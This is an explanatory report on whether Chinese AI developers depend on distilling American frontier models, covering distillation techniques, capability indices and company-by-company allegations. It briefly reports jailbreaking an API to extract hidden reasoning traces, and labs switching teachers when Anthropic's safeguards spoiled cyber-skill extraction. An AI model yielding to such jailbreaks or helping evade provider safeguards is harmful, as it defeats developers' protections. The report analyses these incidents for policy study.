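# Whether AI developers need to distil a leading model to reach the frontier

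## What distillation is and what "necessary" could mean

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. The teacher is usually the stronger model. Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its small, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

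Distillation became a political dispute once developers began to use it on competitors' models. US agencies and some AI companies say that Chinese developers keep up with the best American models largely by distilling them. Some researchers call distillation a useful shortcut that these developers could do without, or think that computing power determines whether they can keep up. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it comes from people meaning different things by "distillation" and "need".

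### How developers build a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers adjust during training. Training happens in stages, which differ considerably in the resources they use.

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The developer collects trillions of tokens of text and code, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The principle is public, but companies guard their model designs, the order of their training steps and much practical know-how. Pretraining also uses most of the compute, or computing power, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a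 research group that tracks AI models, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024.

In mid-training the prediction task stays the same, but the model trains on a smaller set of higher-quality text, such as mathematics, code or long documents, chosen for what the developer wants it to be better at. Good text is scarce, so developers often use other models to clean or rewrite what they have. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article by a developer of the open American model Olmo 3, describes most distillation as benign work of this sort, in which a model generates many tokens to produce a few good ones for training.

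After these two stages, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce good answers to example prompts. The data set is tiny compared with those used in pretraining (Olmo 3's had 20 billion tokens), so SFT needs relatively little compute. The main expense is the answers. People or a stronger model can write them, so most distilled data enters at this stage.

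In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the developer sets the model tasks with results that a program or another model can grade, such as code that must pass tests. The model generates many attempts, and training adjusts its weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. RL therefore needs tasks, graders and compute, and most of the compute goes into generating the attempts. The attempts have to be on-policy, meaning that they come from the model being trained. Interconnects stresses that a developer therefore cannot buy them from a rival's model, as it can with example answers. A teacher can still help in a smaller way by writing tasks or grading results.

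RL's share of training compute has changed quickly. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, with everything DeepSeek added to V3 accounting for about 15%. Frontier models have since improved faster than they did before 2024, and Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on RL at the leading companies. OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits big bets on pretraining, RL and alignment together.

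A teacher model's outputs are training data, one input among several. Toner concludes that distillation can let a developer speed up or skip phases of the work but cannot copy a model wholesale. That would require stealing the model's weights.

### Matching probabilities and training on text

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to transfer what a large model, or a group of ten models, had learned to a single model that took less compute to run. A model assigns some probability to wrong answers, and the pattern of those probabilities reveals a lot about how it generalises. So they trained the new model, the student, to match all the probabilities given by the original, the teacher. They called these probabilities soft targets.

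A model first computes a raw score z for each candidate and then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher T flattens the distribution, so that small probabilities become large enough to affect training. Hinton and colleagues raised T for teacher and student alike and minimised a weighted sum of two terms. In symbols:

L = −(1 − λ) · T² · Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ − λ · ln r

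Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and r is the student's probability for the correct answer at temperature 1. The first term is smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the correct answer, and it worked best with a small weight λ. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T², so the first term is multiplied by T² to compensate.

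Suppose the text is "The cat slept on the" and the correct next word is "mat". The vocabulary has three words, and the teacher's raw scores for them are 4, 3 and 0.

| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 | Effect of soft targets on the student | Effect of the correct word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 72% | 57% | 50% | up | up |
| sofa | 27% | 35% | 20% | up | down |
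| moon | 1% | 8% | 30% | down | down |

Including its minus sign, the sum in the first term is 1.05 for this student and would fall to 0.88 if the student matched the teacher perfectly. Training on the correct word alone lowers the probability of "sofa" along with that of "moon", although cats do sleep on sofas. Training on the soft targets raises the probability of "sofa".

That extra information helps the student a lot. Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. They then trained another student on data with every 3 removed. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it correctly classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

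Today the term "distillation" is used more loosely. A developer sends prompts to a strong model, collects the text it returns and trains its own model to predict that text. Only the second term of the formula remains, with the teacher's word in place of the correct one. If the teacher writes "mat", the developer doesn't learn how likely "sofa" was unless it repeats the prompt many times. The student learns less from each word, so the developer has to compensate by collecting more text and choosing prompts carefully. But the text can be long, and it may include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, which contains far more information than the answer does.

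Outsiders can mostly use only the second method, training on the teacher's text. Companies sell access to their best models through an API, an interface that takes in a prompt and returns text. Matching probabilities requires the teacher's full distribution at every token, which Interconnects points out API models do not expose. Many companies now hide the reasoning traces as well. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, whoever runs the model can read every probability. The accusations between companies therefore concern training on text, which Interconnects prefers to call synthetic data. American companies' terms of service have long forbidden customers to build competing models this way.

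### The frontier and its yardstick

The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any model has reached at a given date. This report uses the frontier of released models, because public measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. The private frontier can be ahead of the public one, because companies also keep stronger models in-house, some of them for generating training data.

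The usual yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It exists because individual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, wear out: at first every model scores near zero, and a year or two later every good model scores near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitch many benchmarks together by assuming that

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

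C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If α is 1, a model with C one unit above D should score 73%, and one with C two units above D should score 88%. A fitting program searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models' scores link their benchmarks.

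Epoch AI scales its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it rates only models with at least four benchmark results. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's list of record holders starts with GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023 and includes OpenAI's o1 at 143 in December 2024 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to a little under a month of progress. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5*, which ranks that model among 248, gives the highest score so far as 173. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts both models at the top of the index.

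The ECI has weaknesses that bear on this dispute. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the overall leader at the time scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but only 164 to its 167 on software. Developers can also tune a model to the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and many Chinese developers release their weights, so the index may overstate how capable their models are.

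### Four readings of "necessary"

When somebody says that a developer needs to distil, the claim can be any of these:

1. Nobody can reach the frontier without distilling.
2. A developer with a given amount of compute cannot reach it without distilling.
3. A follower, meaning a developer whose best model is behind the frontier, cannot hold its present lag without distilling.
4. A developer cannot acquire one particular skill without distilling.

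A developer that sets a record has no stronger released model to learn from, which is nearly a counterexample to the claim that every developer must distil a leading model to reach the frontier. GPT-4, for instance, topped the ECI for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI. But a record-setter might still have learned from a weaker rival, because students sometimes overtake their teachers. Interconnects recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely, in the author's view, because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. Counting a company's own models as teachers would make the claim true, since practically every leading developer distils in that sense. But no government or competitor can cut off a company's access to its own models, so the more useful question is whether developers need to distil a rival's outputs.

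The claim about compute is harder to dismiss, but it means little unless it specifies an amount. DeepSeek-R1, released almost two years after GPT-4, took about a fifth of its compute and scored about 14 points higher. Better methods and data explain part of that, but people disagree about how much distillation explains. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute. The teacher's owner has already paid for the chips, and the follower pays by the token. A clean test would hold compute fixed and train the same model with and without a teacher's outputs.

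A developer might need distillation to stay a constant distance behind the frontier, without ever reaching it. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If their developers lost all access to American outputs, they might fall steadily further behind, or they might slip back a few more months and then advance as fast as before. Distillation would be necessary for keeping pace only in the first case; in the second, it would just make the lag a few months shorter. Experiments on single models cannot distinguish between these outcomes, but the record of the gap over time might.

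The claim that distillation is necessary for a single skill is the easiest to believe. Interconnects calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged", meaning that they are large where a developer has no training pipeline of its own for a skill and small elsewhere. Such needs are also temporary. When the article appeared, Claude was the preferred teacher for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools, but Interconnects expected that advantage to fade within months.

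People switch between these claims without noticing. For example, proof that a teacher's transcripts greatly improved a student's tool use would support the claim about skills, but it would be weak evidence about the lag and no evidence about whether anyone can reach the frontier alone.

In all four cases, it also matters whether a developer needs one particular teacher or just some teacher. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol within a point and a half of one another, well inside the margin of error. A follower that needed a teacher of that class had two companies to choose from, and more if it could use a slightly weaker model. Interconnects observes that there were by then plenty of sources to distil from in mathematics. Anthropic alone can stop a follower that depends on Claude, but stopping one that can use any strong model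 would require every company with such a model to block distillation, including those that publish their weights.

### How the dispute began

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* reports that the small and little-known company said it had matched the chatbots of the most famous AI companies at a fraction of the computing power and cost. The article adds that shares in Western technology companies plunged, and that the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company ever had.

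R1's timing raised suspicion because OpenAI had released o1, then the best reasoning model, only five weeks earlier. R1 scored three points below o1 on the ECI but above every model released before o1. Sources soon alleged that DeepSeek had distilled o1 without permission. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of jailbreaking the API (using prompts that defeat a model's restrictions) to get o1's hidden reasoning traces. DeepSeek could not have matched o1's probabilities because its weights were secret, but Quanta Magazine adds that a developer could still have taught a student a good deal by asking o1 questions and training on the answers. Google soon stopped showing the reasoning traces of its Gemini models, and Interconnects thinks the likely reason was fear of distillation.

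The accusations have since grown more specific. In 2026 Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. OpenAI accused Moonshot that year of distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In November, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents described increasingly sophisticated ways of using the outputs of American models (AsiaOne, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*).

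## The view that distillation is the core of how followers keep up

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the most forceful official statement of this view in a joint cybersecurity advisory published on 8 September 2026. They wrote that Chinese AI companies' distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", and named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu, which makes GLM). According to the agencies, these companies have evaded access rules since at least late 2024 to draw billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

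The agencies write that the "sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication" indicate that distillation is the critical core of these companies' work, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. They also make a milder claim, that distillation lets the companies develop models much faster and more cheaply. This doesn't establish the stronger claim, because a company could save a great deal by distilling and still manage without it. The milder claim does bear on DeepSeek's reputation for thrift. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies point out the company's famous training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data.

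The White House had made a similar charge in April, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the heads of federal agencies that actors, most of them Chinese, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He named no companies, but he predicted trouble for developers who build on "such fragile foundations", since American companies were getting better at detecting distillation. That prediction assumes these developers depend on distillation, because a developer that could do the work alone would lose little if its access were cut off.

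Other holders of the view put it less strongly. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling distillation "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress. People who hold this view mostly claim that these particular followers could not have stayed this close without distillation, which can be true even if it is possible to reach the frontier without a teacher.

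### The campaigns, company by company

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in three rounds. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of together using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic added Alibaba in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), published two days after the agencies' advisory, gave much larger numbers. Each exchange in the table is one request to Claude and its reply, and all the counts are minimums. Opus is the large Claude model that Anthropic sold before Fable and still sells alongside it.

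| Company | Disclosed | Period (2026) | Exchanges | Accounts | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not given | 150,000 | not given | reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | February | not given | 3.4 million | hundreds | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | not given | 13 million | not given | agentic coding, tool use |
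| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | 3,500 at the peak | reasoning traces of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, for agentic work and software |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 | reasoning traces, mostly from Opus |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | not given | reasoning traces of Opus |
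| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | reasoning traces of Opus 4.8, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | coding sessions, for fine-tuning and RL |

Adding up the whole table would count some traffic twice, because Alibaba's June and September figures cover overlapping weeks. The September figures alone total about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The September report also accuses SenseTime, and MiniMax for a second time, but gives no counts for either.

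An outdated total is still in circulation. In October the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published a report whose online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, gives a headline figure of 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts. It adds February's 16 million exchanges to June's 28.8 million but leaves out September's. The total Anthropic alleges is at least four times larger.

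The number of reported exchanges has also grown sharply. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February, and then 80 times as many in a fortnight in July. Anthropic was building new tools to spot such traffic throughout this period, so better detection may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

Anthropic can see only its own traffic, but the agencies describe a wider set of teacher models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* lists those that DeepSeek allegedly used: four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT, and Grok 4. The skills it allegedly distilled included agentic work, question answering, and creative and occupational writing. The agencies connect this data with R1 and V3, but Grok 4 came out in July 2025, half a year after R1, the model that started the dispute. Some of the data must therefore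 have gone into later versions and can't help explain R1.

Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, including Claude Fable 5. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* says that Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, claimed it was on par with Fable 5, and was immediately accused of having distilled Western models. Fable 5 had taken the ECI record only in June, so its outputs could have been used in K3's final fine-tuning, but hardly in its pretraining. In its own account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic names only Opus.

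The remaining allegations are less substantial. The Next Web reports that the agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, StepFun of taking reasoning and coding skills that winter, and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 of evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil OpenAI's models and those of other American companies. Just Security notes that Google has documented similar attempts against Gemini.

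### How outputs could carry a follower

Distillation would help explain how Chinese companies stay so close to the leaders with so much less hardware. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%. Yet Chinese models trail by months rather than years. On this view, training on the leading models' outputs gives followers part of what the leaders paid for in chips and research.

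On this view, distillation spares followers much of the expense of finding out what works. Before a company has a model that can, say, repair a large program unaided, it has to try many mixtures of data, kinds of practice task and ways of grading the results. Most of these attempts fail, and a follower can skip many of them by copying the successful result. Anthropic says that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities in "a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently.

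A leading model's outputs contain worked examples of its skills, though they don't reveal how it was trained. When Claude repairs a program, the transcript records which files it opened, which causes it considered, which test it ran and what it did when the test failed. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of such transcripts trains a student model to work in the same way. If the transcripts include reasoning traces, the training data also shows why each step followed from the last. Anthropic found Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all trying to extract these traces, presumably for this reason.

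This can also reduce the compute a follower needs for its own RL. Suppose a model repairs a certain kind of faulty program once in 1,000 attempts. If training on a teacher's transcripts raises the success rate to one in ten, the same chips produce a hundred times as many successes for RL to reinforce. The student still generates the attempts itself, so they are on-policy, as RL requires.

Teacher models can contribute to RL more directly. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide and used the grades as rewards in training. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, provide solutions and filter training data, and Xiaomi had it reconstruct the software environments in which users' coding sessions had taken place. These uses blur the distinction between collecting example answers from a model and using it for research work. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude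 to help with its model designs and internal infrastructure. If so, Alibaba was relying on an American model in a way that isn't distillation, and a ban on training with Claude's outputs would not cover it.

The choice of targets is the next piece of the argument. In February Anthropic wrote that each campaign had gone after Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", namely agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. If followers had wanted nothing more than cheap text, any model would have done, including their own. Instead they broke a competitor's rules to get examples of what that competitor did best. This fits the narrower claim that a developer needs a teacher for particular skills, and it fits the "jagged" benefits that Interconnects describes. Whether it extends to general capability is less clear. Anthropic argues that it does, because reasoning ability affects performance on nearly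 every task, and adds that in its own research distillation delivered significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It gives no figures for those experiments. (The section on how much capability passes from teacher to student takes up what such volumes could buy.)

It also matters how quickly a follower can start distilling a new model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A follower that can switch this quickly need not fall further behind each time the leader releases a better model, because it can distil that model too. On this view, the lag is roughly the time it takes to collect outputs, train on them and release the result.

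It is only one episode, though, and it shows a preference for the newest teacher more clearly than a need for it. Zhipu's behaviour is evidence against such a need. Its researchers tried to collect cyber skills from Fable, found that Anthropic's safeguards were spoiling the results, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. They apparently thought a somewhat weaker or more distant teacher was still worth having.

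Some people infer the value of distillation from the companies' willingness to break the rules. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that the companies went ahead because they expected to lose very little compared with the value of what they extracted. That is a good argument for penalties but weak evidence that the companies depend on distillation. A company with almost nothing to lose will distil even for a small benefit, so its decision to do so shows only that there was some benefit.

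Distillation may also matter even if it is not the core of how followers keep up. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December), tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap between American and Chinese models if American companies deliberately slowed down to gain time for safety work. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased RL environments, espionage, returning employees and help from American models in research. The homegrown part would keep growing during a slowdown, while much of what comes from American models would stall with them.

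They single out distillation among the American-derived channels because of its "plausibly significant influence" relative to how fixable it is. If companies can shut off distillation more easily than governments can stop smuggling or persuade engineers to stay, it may deserve attention first even if it accounts for a modest share of the total. But this argument assumes that distillation can be fixed. Zhipu changed teacher models easily, which is a reason to doubt that.

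### What the counts leave open

Hardly anyone disputes that Chinese companies distil American models. Toner, who served on OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of it. People disagree about how much distillation contributes to their progress, and the public evidence on that is much weaker than one would infer from the size of the numbers.

The counts come from the companies that own the models, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs or repeat the attribution. SCSP shares the providers' concern but labels the figures "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts". Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, in some cases with corroboration from others in the industry. It also competes with the accused companies and has long campaigned for chip export controls, which it says distillation undermines, though these interests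 do not make the counts wrong. OpenAI has similar interests but has been more cautious at least once. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that its co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

A deeper difficulty is that we cannot tell from traffic what a company trained on. According to Anthropic's own September report, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but part of the traffic was only customer service. Anthropic also counted over 3 million exchanges from Zhipu in ten days in June, but Zhipu used most of them to clean text it had already collected. The number of exchanges can therefore be far larger than the number of new training examples.

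Anthropic makes its firmest connection in the case of Alibaba, saying that the transcripts helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Even then, a reader would need to know how well those models would have done without the transcripts, and neither company has published such a comparison. Just Security argues for sanctions but concedes that the gain from any campaign is difficult to measure from the outside and probably varies with the skill being taught and the student's own training pipeline. Sokhansanj, a critic of the proposed restrictions, says that policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes before they act on it.

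Some evidence comes from the models themselves. The Jamestown Foundation cites a study that ranked Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 as the most likely products of distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pointed to watermarks from American models. Such traces are better evidence than traffic data that a model learned from a rival's text. They are little help in estimating how much of that text it used, and they don't always imply intent, because any developer that trains on the web will pick up some of the many texts ChatGPT wrote.

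Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios, for the White House, concedes in NSTM-4 that foreign developers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models through distillation, and instead create similar models to sell at a lower price. Distillation could still be how they keep up, but the concession counts somewhat against the idea that it could take a developer to the frontier. Some of the apparent catching-up may also be superficial, if distilled models do better on benchmarks than in use.

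China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The day after the September advisory, the Ministry of Commerce said that the charges had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. Calling the technique neutral doesn't answer the accusation, because the agencies and Anthropic both accept that distillation is legitimate in itself but object to taking a competitor's outputs without permission. Whether the practice is lawful is also irrelevant to whether Chinese developers depend on it.

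In private, Chinese officials seem to have been slightly more accommodating. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

The Reuters review that AsiaOne carried in November is valuable because it does not rely on the American companies' logs. It draws on 300-odd documents, including academic papers, patents, recruitment notices, company disclosures and government texts. The reporters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data.

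Some of the papers describe the process in detail. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with the smaller GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They then used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems, so that a smaller model could learn to organise such work.

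A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it as often as it likes. The Shanghai researchers, who were distilling models themselves, warned that relying too heavily on the technique could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by more advanced companies. Their warning is close to the American officials' diagnosis.

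But these examples concern small or specialised students, and the teachers were often old. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but do not instruct anyone to distil American models. The review therefore shows that distillation is common and organised, but not that China's best models depend on it. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) describes both the prevalence of distillation and its effect on the technology race as uncertain.

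The US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two other people Reuters interviewed, who know how Chinese developers work, disputed this. They said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

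## The view that distillation is a shortcut followers could do without

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped to build Olmo 3, holds much the same position as the two people who disagreed with Washington's account. He accepts that Chinese companies distil American models and that it helps them. But in February 2026 he wrote there that he wouldn't call it a crucial factor in their post-training (everything after mid-training, chiefly SFT and RL), and by the summer he thought its importance was shrinking. Lambert has first-hand experience of the methods in dispute. He also has a stake in the dispute, since he builds open models, uses other companies' models to make training data and opposes restrictions on distillation.

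### What distilled data does in training

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes distilled data as a way to start teaching a model a skill. A follower works around the restrictions on a rival's API to extract reasoning traces, then trains its own model on them in SFT or mid-training. SFT data sets have typically covered about a million prompts. After this training, the student model approaches the task in roughly the right way but still performs far below Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. To reach their level, the developer has the student generate more examples, discards the bad ones, trains it on the rest and then runs RL at length.

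This division of labour is fairly new. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand say that developers of earlier models could get very close to the frontier just by scaling up SFT. A million agentic transcripts from Claude or GPT would have brought a follower much closer to the frontier then than they would now, because RL now contributes a larger share of the final performance.

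Florian Brand, of the AI company Prime Intellect, says that a model learns its conversational habits in supervised fine-tuning and its strong capabilities in reinforcement learning. He thinks this is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. If he is right, a model that does so was probably fine-tuned on Claude's text, but this is poor evidence that its abilities came from Claude.

Lambert and Brand also argue that if distillation were what made these models good, anyone could catch up with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 by training on their outputs, and nobody has. That is a good reason to think distillation isn't enough, but it doesn't show that followers could do without it.

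The case of Kimi K3 is less clear than Lambert suggests. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he writes that distillation contributed to "a relatively small degree" at most, and cites the model's high rankings, including third place on Artificial Analysis's index. But rankings don't show how a model got its abilities, and he wrote this two months before Anthropic accused Moonshot in September. He argues more convincingly that Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to K3 or GLM-5.2, but that doesn't rule out distillation from Opus.

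A direct measurement would settle much of this question. Brand would like to know how much better a student model performs, all else being equal, when trained on data from the latest Claude rather than from an open model two generations older. He doubts that any company will publish the answer, because the company would have to reveal how it got the traces. For now, this view depends heavily on practitioners' judgement.

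### Why another model's text is off-policy

In SFT the student learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that a student trained only on a teacher's text never sees its own errors during training, so its errors compound later. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, likewise explains that a student that makes an early mistake the teacher never makes will drift further and further from the situations it saw in training.

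Suppose a student model has learned to repair programs from Claude's transcripts, and a repair takes 50 steps. Until it makes its first mistake, the student errs on 1% of steps. In one repair, it opens the wrong file at step 12. Claude always opened the right one, so the transcripts contain no example of noticing this mistake and going back. The student edits the wrong file, the test fails in an unfamiliar way, and the next edit is little better than a guess.

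This student completes 61% of 50-step repairs without an error (0.99⁵⁰). If it never recovers from a first error, it takes an average of 11 wrong steps per repair, rising to 37 when the repair is 100 steps long. If it always got back on track at the next step, it would average half a wrong step over 50 steps and one over 100. For a small error rate ε and a length L, the number of wrong steps grows roughly with εL² if the student never recovers and with εL if it always recovers at the next step.

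Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, takes these growth rates from research on agents that learn by imitating an expert, and warns that they are only an analogy for language models. Real students do better than the hopeless student above, partly because their teachers' transcripts include mistakes and corrections, though the student may make different mistakes from the teacher's.

RL trains the student to recover from its own mistakes. The student opens the wrong file in some of its attempts, and in a few of those it corrects the mistake. When such an attempt passes the tests, training makes that recovery more likely. Claude's transcripts can't replace this practice, however good they are.

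There is a form of distillation that avoids the problem. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores every token:

score = ln(teacher's probability for the token / student's probability for it)

If the student gave a token a 40% probability and the teacher would have given it 10%, the score is ln(0.10 / 0.40), or about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. Scoring each token gives the student far more information per attempt than RL, which usually gives a single score for the whole attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites the Qwen3 team's estimate that the method took about a tenth of the chip time that RL did and gave better results.

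A follower can't easily do this with a rival's model, because the method requires the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, which closed APIs don't provide. Lambert notes that both models must also divide text into tokens the same way. Developers therefore mostly use their own models as teachers. Hugging Face found that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra all train separate specialists, in areas such as mathematics and code, and then distil them into one model. The specialists are usually the same size as the student.

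A Chinese company can rely heavily on distillation without relying on an American company. Lambert says in his lecture that leading models now need synthetic data to reach the frontier. He thinks followers could do without a rival's outputs, a much narrower claim than saying they could do without distillation.

### Why followers distil anyway

If a company can manage without a rival's outputs, the obvious reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts to get them is to save money. Lambert estimates that a human judgement of which answer is better costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. For a million prompts, human judgements would cost at least $1 million and the model's would cost less than $10,000.

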